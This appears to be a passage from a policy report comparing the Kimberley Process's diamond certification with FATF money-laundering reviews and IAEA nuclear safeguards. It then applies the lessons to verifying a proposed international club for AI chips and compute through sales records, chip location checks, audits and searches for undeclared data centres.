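But the team saw only the parcels that exporters chose to submit. In 2016–2018 these made up about 8 per cent of estimated production, so even perfect checks would have missed the rest. The team's reports are on the members-only part of the KP's website, so outsiders can't tell how many parcels the team refused.

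It also lacked the evidence that could have exposed dealers who sold a few stones legally and smuggled the rest. The framework called for inspections of purchases, sales and stocks, but officials either did not carry them out or did not share the results with the KP, according to Rough & Polished's *Failed embargo, new crises* (2025), which summarises a longer IPIS study. Without those results, nobody could compare what a buying house had bought with what it exported.

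The team's independence was also open to question. JCK reported that the team's former head, Peter Meeus, became a special adviser to the country's president and mines ministry. He had left the team by then and may have been useful to both sides, but monitors who might later work for the state they are monitoring have a reason to be lenient.

Approval before export therefore probably kept most of the legal channel clean, but it also kept the channel very small. A permanent team in Bangui that cleared parcels within days could have allowed more legal exports, but the KP had no budget of its own to pay for one.

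### What it cost the miners

Diamond miners in the Central African Republic depend on credit. They can dig for weeks or months without finding a stone, so a buyer advances them food and equipment in return for the right to buy what they find. Much of this system collapsed in 2013. Anti-balaka violence drove many Muslim buyers into Cameroon, and the suspension cut off the legal sales that had financed the remaining buyers.

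Accounts of prices differ. The IPIS study found that miners often sold stones for a fraction of their value, because traders deducted a premium for the risk of handling them. Beevor heard that smugglers sometimes paid miners more than the old buyers had, since they had no advances to recover. Both accounts can be true, and in both cases miners had lost their source of credit. Even in the compliant zones, investors stayed away because they thought the partly suspended trade was too risky.

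Many miners moved to gold, which they could finance more easily and sell in any village. The KP had no rules on gold, and armed groups followed the miners. A former UN investigator told Beevor that conflict financing had probably not fallen overall but just shifted from diamonds to gold.

The suspension was only one cause of this, because the war would have damaged the trade anyway and gold prices also rose. In Boda, one of the reopened zones, improved security allowed Muslim miners to return and work alongside Christians, and the IPIS study attributes this partly to the reopening. Overall, there is strong evidence that the suspension pushed trade underground, but little that it deprived armed groups of much money.

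### How the last restrictions ended

The KP lifted the remaining restrictions at its Dubai Plenary in November 2024. The decision followed a review mission from 9 to 15 September, led by South Africa, which visited important diamond areas. Feriel Zerouki, president of the World Diamond Council, said the mission had found that the country met the minimum requirements (JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*). According to DMCC, the KP's chair said the decision was unanimous.

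Supporters of lifting the ban had good arguments. The UN panel found that military operations since 2021 had greatly weakened armed groups' hold on mines. Even the Civil Society Coalition backed the decision, arguing that the ban had helped smugglers more than mining communities (Jeffay (2024), in *CAR "Needs Support" as Diamond Ban is Lifted*).

It is much less clear that the whole country would have passed the four tests in the 2015 framework. On 23 September, eight days after the mission ended, an armed group attacked state forces in Sam Ouandja, an eastern diamond town, and seized weapons before withdrawing. The UN panel also reported that the anti-fraud unit could not operate in seven small-scale mining areas, including the eastern diamond centre of Bria, because of armed groups or continuing military operations. The framework named that unit as part of the government control a zone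 needed.

Politics probably mattered as much as the mission's findings in the decision to lift the embargo. Russia first put the proposal on the agenda when it held the chair in 2020–2021, and the Emirates pressed for it in 2024. IPIS, a member of the Civil Society Coalition, wrote in *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* (2024) that the debate in Dubai gave little attention to UN and NGO reports of insecurity in mining areas.

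Russia also had interests in the country through the Wagner group, whose mercenaries had fought for the government since before the 2021 offensive. They moved into mining and reportedly set up a diamond trading company, Diamville. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, they blocked official inspections at the Ndassima gold mine and threatened state agents who tried to enter. The Russian state largely took over Wagner's operations after its leader died in 2023. Because these forces fight for the government, diamonds that fund them are not conflict diamonds under the KP's definition, even if the forces use violence against miners. A review mission could record their presence, but no KP rule covered it.

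The Plenary required only that the government report its progress at two KP meetings in 2025. IPIS warned that a rise in exports would now be hard to interpret, because it could mean that less was being smuggled out or that dealers were bringing in foreign stones, including Russian diamonds under Western sanctions. As in Ghana, the production estimates are only a loose check. Exports well above 450,000 carats a year would look suspicious, but dealers could add several hundred thousand foreign carats without reaching that level.

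## Money-laundering reviews and nuclear safeguards: two checks tied to penalties

Even in the Central African Republic, where outsiders approved each parcel before export, the KP saw only the stones that dealers chose to submit. Two other international systems also depend on states' cooperation but attach firmer consequences to failure, so comparing them with the KP helps identify which part of its system is weak. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, reviews countries with teams drawn from other governments, as the KP does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, starts from states' own declarations, as the KP does with its statistics.

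### How FATF evaluates a country

FATF and its regional partner bodies judge more than 200 countries and territories against the same 40 recommendations. The regional bodies follow FATF's method closely. For example, the group for eastern and southern Africa rewrote its procedures to match FATF's 2022 changes (ESAAMLG, 2025). The current round of evaluations began in 2024, under procedures FATF updated in October 2022 (FATF, 2022). Countries now face an evaluation every six years instead of about every ten, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence.

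The evaluation team is made up of specialists in law, finance and policing from other countries, supported by FATF's permanent staff. FATF's rules require members to contribute a minimum number of assessors, whereas some KP Participants had never sent anyone on a review by 2010. The team first compares the country's laws with the recommendations on paper, a step set out in FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2017). It also asks other governments how well the country cooperates with their investigations. It then visits for about two weeks, roughly twice as long as a KP team, and meets banks and other private firms as well as officials.

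The team rates the country's laws on each of the 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and separately rates the results on 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low". A country that requires banks to report suspicious payments could get a good grade for the law and a poor one for results if banks rarely file reports or prosecutors never use them. A KP team has no separate scale for recording that dealers ignore procedures that are good on paper.

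FATF publishes the full report with the grades. The country then has three years to correct its key deficiencies, according to a summary by AMLP Forum. If it fails, it may go before the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that prepares the public lists. A country with very poor grades can be reviewed by the group sooner. In the previous round, getting either of the two lowest grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations was enough to start that review.

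FATF keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to an action plan and report on it regularly. FATF calls on all governments to protect their financial systems from countries on the "black list". As of 30 October 2026, the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar.

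Monaco's case shows how a country gets off the grey list. FATF listed it in June 2024 and made a preliminary finding in June 2026 that it had substantially completed its action plan (NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026)). Assessors still had to visit and check, according to Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*. FATF removed Monaco on 30 October, 28 months after listing it. The same day, it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Four months earlier, it had removed Algeria and Namibia and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026)). Countries move on and off the lists several times a year, which makes the threat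 of listing credible.

### What a listing does, and to whom

FATF relies on governments and private firms to act on its lists, because it can't fine a country or close its banks. In October 2026, the US Treasury told American banks to take the lists into account in their policies. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) links the latest changes to the extra checks that firms make on customers in high-risk countries. These checks cost money, so a bank may prefer to drop the customer.

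Estimates of the damage vary. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Some of this large effect may come from the problems that got a country listed, since investors can see weak institutions for themselves. In a 2016 paper for the Center for Global Development, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records of payments between banks and found a more modest effect. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, and the number they sent didn't change. The two papers measure different things, but both suggest that a listing hurts a country financially even when no government imposes formal sanctions.

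Critics say that powerful states escape listing, and their usual example is the United States. In 2016 its evaluators gave it the lowest grade both for transparency about who owns companies and for results in that area, but FATF has never listed it because its better grades elsewhere kept it clear of the thresholds. Counting grades is a flawed method because one serious gap in a huge financial centre could help more criminals than a dozen gaps in a small economy. Another example is Russia, which FATF suspended from membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put on the black list.

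The criticism isn't entirely fair, as FATF has grey-listed two of its own members, Turkey and South Africa. It also listed the United Arab Emirates from March 2022 to February 2024, while the KP took no public action over the large gap between the values of the Emirates' diamond imports and exports. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on its members and richer countries, and to spare most of the least developed countries.

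Like the KP, FATF decides by consensus, but a single FATF member can't necessarily veto a decision. When FATF moved to list Pakistan in February 2018, Turkey was reportedly the last country still opposed, and it could not stop the listing by itself. By the time members debate a listing, evaluators have also published their findings and grades, so a government that wants to protect a friendly country has to explain why the usual rule shouldn't apply.

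FATF's main weakness is that it has no reliable measure of how much money criminals launder through a given country. Better grades are therefore evidence that the authorities have built a system and use it, but much weaker evidence that laundering has fallen. FATF's reviewers can at least compare what officials tell them with what banks and foreign investigators say, while KP teams often had no comparable sources.

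### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the IAEA, called safeguards, to confirm that they aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. Each state declares its facilities and its stocks of uranium and plutonium, and reports changes. The IAEA then checks the declarations using inspectors it employs and trains.

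The basic calculation is a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

This is the same kind of calculation that outsiders try to make for diamonds, but the IAEA has the stock figures that KP members don't report. Its inspectors also test those figures by counting and weighing containers and sending samples to the Agency's laboratories. An operator who takes material and adjusts the accounts to hide it still risks an inspector finding a container that is too light.

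The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. To decide how large a discrepancy matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. It also sets timeliness goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

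| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These figures also help the Agency plan inspections. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone could take 8 kg by emptying four of them. Inspectors who measure 44 containers at random have about a 91 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four. An inspector who opened one container in a hundred, a higher rate than in the main American programme of random diamond inspections, would have a 4 per cent chance. A careful thief could instead take a little from every container, so inspectors also need to measure some of them very precisely. The KP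 has no figure for how many smuggled carats would be serious, so it has no similar basis for deciding how many mines or parcels a team should check.

Inspectors can't measure everything every month, so between visits they rely on seals, which show whether someone has opened a container, and cameras, which record movements in and out of storage. As long as the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can trust an earlier measurement. The Agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

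Accounting has limits at very large plants. In a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so safeguards there depend heavily on cameras and frequent inspections. Safeguards also differ between states. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises accept only voluntary safeguards on facilities they choose, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

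### Iran before the bombing

Iran's case illustrates what safeguards can detect. Inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared as nuclear. In May 2025, after a years-long investigation, the IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

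The IAEA relied partly on outsiders. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israeli intelligence later supplied documents on other sites. Kimberley Process cases in Brazil and Ghana also began with outsiders. But the IAEA could send its own inspectors to follow up a tip and take samples, and Iran's declarations gave them a definite record to check their findings against. Uranium at an undeclared site was evidence of a violation, whatever Iran said it was for.

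On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board found Iran in non-compliance. Part of the finding, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), was that "the Agency is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Iran's safeguards agreement allows the board to act on that basis, without proof that Iran had built or even planned a bomb, so a state can't protect itself simply by withholding information. The KP had no comparable rule that it was willing to apply to Venezuela.

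The Agency also knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium. It put the stock enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from the plants' past operating records. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which agrees with the ten weapons reported in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The unverified 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. By contrast, the correction to Botswana's diamond production for 2024 was more than a third of the figure first published.

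### Iran after access ended

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's decision, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement in November. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and interrupted the remaining inspections.

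By June 2026 the Agency could not report the current size, composition or location of a uranium stock that it had previously measured to a tenth of a kilogram. It was relying on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

The position had barely improved by November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The highly enriched uranium had gone unverified for about 17 months, when the usual goal is one month. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later, they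 still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

Letting inspectors back in would not fully restore the Agency's knowledge. They could weigh whatever uranium Iran presented, but the break in continuity of knowledge would make it harder to establish that Iran had presented all of it. The problem is worse for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, Iran ended access to the workshops that make them, so the Agency lost track of how many there were.

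Iran's foreign ministry spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks are a poor explanation for the June 2025 finding, which came before the first bomb fell and concerned failures since 2019. They better explain why inspections stopped, since a state at war has an understandable reason not to tell anyone where its most valuable material is. But Iran let inspectors into Bushehr while keeping them out of other undamaged sites. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States pointed out that the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged sites either. The United States had bombed those sites and was still at war with Iran, which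 made the request for access harder to accept.

On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In the KP, any one of those three could have blocked the decision. The board was still slow to act. The four Western governments said the Agency's statute required the referral once the board had found non-compliance, but the board had postponed it for nearly 15 months in the hope that Iran would cooperate.

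The vote may lead to nothing, because Russia and China can veto action in the Security Council. The last referral, in 2006, led to a series of sanctions. The Council suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they returned in 2025 (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). Iran was already under UN sanctions and on FATF's black list when the board referred it again, and it still kept inspectors out. Iran's president said in September that the country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

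### Which feature of the Kimberley system is weak?

| | Kimberley Process | FATF | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Volunteers from governments, industry and civil society | Officials from other countries, with permanent staff | The Agency's own inspectors |
| Consent | The host invites each visit | Evaluation is a duty, but the host still arranges access | Given in advance by treaty, though a state can still shut inspectors out |
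| Independent measurement | Rare | None of laundering itself; evidence from banks and foreign authorities | Weighing, samples, seals, cameras and satellite images |
| Publication | Reports usually for members only | Full reports and grades | Reports on a country are confidential until the board releases them |
| Decision rule | Consensus, including the accused state | Consensus, but one objector may not be enough | Majority vote of the board |
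| Penalty | Suspension of trade or removal | Public listing, on which banks and governments act | Report to the Security Council, where five states have a veto |

Peer review can't be the whole of the KP's problem, because FATF also uses reviewers from other governments and regularly lists countries that do badly. Self-reporting can't be either, because the IAEA starts from states' declarations and has still caught a state that left sites out. Even a false declaration is useful, since it commits the government to an account that inspectors can disprove. Secrecy matters less than the KP's critics often suggest. The IAEA's country reports are confidential at first, but its board has still acted on them.

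The KP is weak because it usually has no independent evidence to test either its peer reviews or its members' self-reported statistics. The same government supplies both the account a visiting team hears and the statistics, so the two can agree and both be wrong. KP reviewers did well when they had independent evidence. In the Republic of Congo in 2004, a flight over the supposed mining area and an outside estimate of capacity were enough to discredit five million carats of exports.

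The main objection to this explanation is Zimbabwe, which members declined to suspend in 2009 despite their own team's report on Marange. The decision rule was therefore a separate weakness. Majority voting, as at the IAEA, would have helped, and so might FATF's practice of publishing grades and automatically sending bad cases to a listing review. But a different voting rule would not have helped with Ghana's exports in 2005, when the KP's team had too little evidence to justify action.

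Three systems are also too few to isolate one cause, and they deal with very different things. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, while the Democratic Republic of Congo alone had an estimated 700,000 small-scale diamond miners. Inspectors could never weigh everything those miners dig up. But the KP could require stock figures, commission regular surveys of production capacity and let reviewers choose which mines to visit. It has used the first two, in the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo, but only after a crisis.

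## What a certified-compute club could check today

Advanced AI chips are much easier to trace than diamonds, and several researchers have proposed an arrangement like the KP for them. In a certified-compute club, states would trade advanced AI chips, or time on them, only with members certified as following agreed rules on AI. "Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train AI models (build them from data) and to run them.

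### Why chips could support a club

Very few companies can make these chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Most excluded states could not replace these suppliers for many years. China is the main exception, because Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make, though these chips have so far trailed Nvidia's best.

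Developers also need enormous numbers of chips and the electricity to run them. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them use more power than 10,000 American homes.

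### What the proposals would certify

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies. Each state would regulate the AI developers on its territory, and the organisation would judge whether it did so to an agreed standard. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified states and refuse to sell those states AI chips. KP reviews similarly assess how a government oversees its companies, so this plan could share their weakness of passing countries that have good procedures but dishonest companies.

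*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) starts from a smaller group, the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and stop non-members from undercutting them, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The benefits matter because the threat of exclusion is weak against a state that gains little from membership, as Venezuela showed.

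*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most demanding plan. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (single calculations) and place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. The drafters call their thresholds guesses that need more study. Certification under this plan would depend mostly on counting and watching chips, and much less on judging a regulator.

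None of these proposals takes the KP as its main model. Trager and his colleagues looked to aviation, shipping and FATF, while O'Keefe looked to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Yet the KP's central rule is a ban on trade with uncertified states, which it has tested for more than twenty years.

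The United States came close to building a version run by one country. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers, with few limits on chip exports to close allies, caps for most countries and a near-total ban for rivals. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some form of tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland and more action against smuggling. But Washington alone would have assigned the tiers, and a country's tier depended more on its alliances than on any inspection.

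### Counting chips as companies make and sell them

Sales records are the most mature tool. Chip designers know how many chips they ordered and who bought them first, so a club could compare the factories' output with its members' purchases, which nobody can do for diamonds. American exporters also need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send advanced chips to China and some other countries, and their applications name the buyer and the intended use.

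However, a record with the right number of chips can still name the wrong customer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, on orders Huawei had placed through other companies. TSMC knew exactly how many pieces it had made. Brazil's mining department had a similar problem when it accepted receipts in a dead man's name, though it didn't have reliable quantities either.

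Records also become less useful once the first buyer resells the chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is at least 20 times the bottom, whereas the top of the UN's range for the Central African Republic's diamond production was only 1.7 times the bottom. Surprisingly, experts know less about the flow of chips, which have serial numbers, than about stones dug from riverbeds. The serial numbers help only if someone checks them after the sale.

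Criminal cases give a rough lower limit on smuggling. Sputnik's *US Cybersecurity Firms Back Bill to Prevent AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), citing NBC, reports that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. If all of that was servers, at about $40,000 a chip, it would amount to about 60,000 chips. No court has yet tested the $2.5 billion figure, and a single case can't show how much other smugglers moved. In June the Commerce Department closed a possible loophole that had let chips reach embargoed countries through third countries.

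Better records would not help if the exporting state wanted the sale to go through. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms while investigators looked into rerouted chips, but also that documents showed the administration approving huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

### Finding out where a chip is

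In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of locating chips in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by a research centre at Georgetown University. They preferred a system of "pings" backed by physical inspections. A computer at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The time this takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

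greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a computer in Singapore and a chip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, because that round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. This check works well for Singapore but less well for Hanoi, which is under 200 km from the Chinese border, so a few milliseconds of ordinary delay could make it unclear which country a chip is in.

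The answer is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection of its key. A chip that doesn't answer may be in the wrong country, broken or switched off. This resembles Venezuela's missing reports, except that an inspector would know which chip to look for and where it was supposed to be. The CSET researchers thought the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but warned that its shortcomings had received too little attention. They also wanted an independent body to run the computers that send the pings, to avoid conflicts of interest like the diamond industry's in Ghana.

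No American law required location checks as of 4 December 2026, but the Chip Security Act was close to passing. It would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips shipped abroad. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the Senate Banking Committee's chair had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that his approval was the last one needed to attach them. Faisal also wrote that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing the same day that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

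The bill leaves the method open and would accept facility inspections, company statements or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Which method Commerce chooses matters more than whether the law exists. If Commerce accepted company statements alone, it would repeat the KP's reliance on self-certification, with companies in place of governments.

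The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but it already had Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install the software, which can support American government audits. So the parts of a location system exist, and the main thing missing is a regulator to run one and follow up on failures.

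### Visiting declared data centres

American officials already visit some foreign buyers, before approving a licence or after the goods arrive. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had only about a dozen officers posted abroad to make these visits, and they cover every kind of controlled export. Like a KP team, they need the host government's cooperation.

The bureau is stricter than the KP was when a government doesn't cooperate, though. The KP waited three years for Venezuela and then let it choose its own terms. Under a policy the bureau announced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau starts the process of adding the buyer to a list of companies it can't verify. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the buyer to a list that blocks most purchases of American technology.

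Visitors to a data centre could do a material balance with chips:

missing chips = opening stock + purchases − recorded sales − recorded scrap − chips counted

This should be much more accurate than the diamond version, because every term is a whole number that someone can check against a document. A diamond dealer who has sold 1,000 carats illegally can cover the loss by buying another 1,000, but a data centre can't replace a missing chip without changing the list of serial numbers.

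Audit timing is a weak point. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits and doesn't require random or short-notice ones, so an owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman notes having no legal background, but the criticism is fair. The KP has the same problem because hosts arrange its visits. The committee's version also gave Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose its requirements.

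Even an honest count shows only which chips are in the building. Inspectors would need different tools to find out what the owner is doing with them.

### Checking what the chips are used for

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) say inspectors would have to confirm both that a developer's declared uses of compute follow the rules and that it has no large undeclared uses. The researchers propose six fairly independent layers of checks. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate devices attached to the chips, which could record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

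A method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 shows how chip-based records might work:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a coded fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors pick a sample of chips and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer has to show which training run produced each one, and inspectors repeat small parts of that run to see whether they get the same result.

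A false declaration would have to match the fingerprints as well as the developer's own paperwork. Diamonds offer nothing comparable.

These tools are much less mature than sales records or pings. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some of the technology did not exist yet and that some was untested against determined cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which is sensible when the state under inspection may want to deceive. Harack's *AI Verification* (April 2026) argues that new tools could make the checks credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. If he is right, a club could answer the commercial-secrecy objection that held back the KP's statistics, but it would be relying on tools still unproven in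 working data centres.

Developers now do part of a model's training by having it produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. This can look much like serving ordinary customers if a device measures only power use or the amount of traffic.

The human layers could start immediately, but they would need strong protection for sources, given what happened to Farai Maguwu after he spoke to the KP's monitor in Zimbabwe.

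For now, outsiders rely mostly on the companies to learn how compute is used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and describes a plan to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That access would give them far more information than a KP team gets in a week. But Anthropic volunteered, as the first ten countries did for KP reviews, and a club would worry more about the developers that did not.

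### Looking for undeclared sites

How hard it is to find a hidden data centre depends on how large it has to be. A rough calculation is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Assuming developers achieve 40 per cent of that and train for 100 days, they would need the following:

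| Size of training run | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Newer chips would reduce all these numbers, and a longer run would need fewer chips.

Satellite images are already useful for checking the largest sites, because a 41-megawatt data centre needs a substantial electricity supply and rows of cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track large AI data centres. But the images don't show which chips are inside, or whether there are any. A 4-megawatt site could be part of an ordinary commercial data centre, and 290 chips could fit in an office building. Electricity records might reveal an unexplained customer, but the government under suspicion would often control access to them.

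Baker and colleagues also mention large, decentralised collections of chips, which would have no single site for a satellite to find. To detect them, a club would probably depend on sales records, intelligence and informants, much as the IAEA depended on outsiders to learn of Iran's plant at Natanz.

Smuggled chips make the search more urgent. If the 10,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's low estimate were all H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month and one of 10²⁶ in under ten months. Smuggled chips probably go to many buyers, so this is a worst case for that number of chips.

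### Capable models that need less compute

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

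This is a problem for rules that begin at 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in American proposals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said such a rule alone could miss capable models, according to IT Home's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs in Training* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than most rivals'.

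If a club lowers its compute threshold, inspectors have to find smaller sites. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations cuts the power needed for a 100-day run at the threshold from 41 megawatts to 4, so satellites that can pick out the larger site may well miss the smaller one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 10²⁴ would have covered a Claude model trained with 10²⁵ operations, but a club that adopted it would have to look for violations that need only a few hundred chips.

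The disclosure also shows how wrong outsiders can be about a well-known company. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he lowered the H100 figure to perhaps 25,000, partly because he had assumed 8-bit calculations, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and now thought Anthropic had used 16-bit. A threshold therefore needs to specify which operations it counts.

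An outside estimate of a data centre's size can still put an upper limit on what its owner could have trained there in a given time. It can't show what the owner did train, just as the geologists' figure for Ghana's capacity couldn't show how many diamonds its miners had dug.

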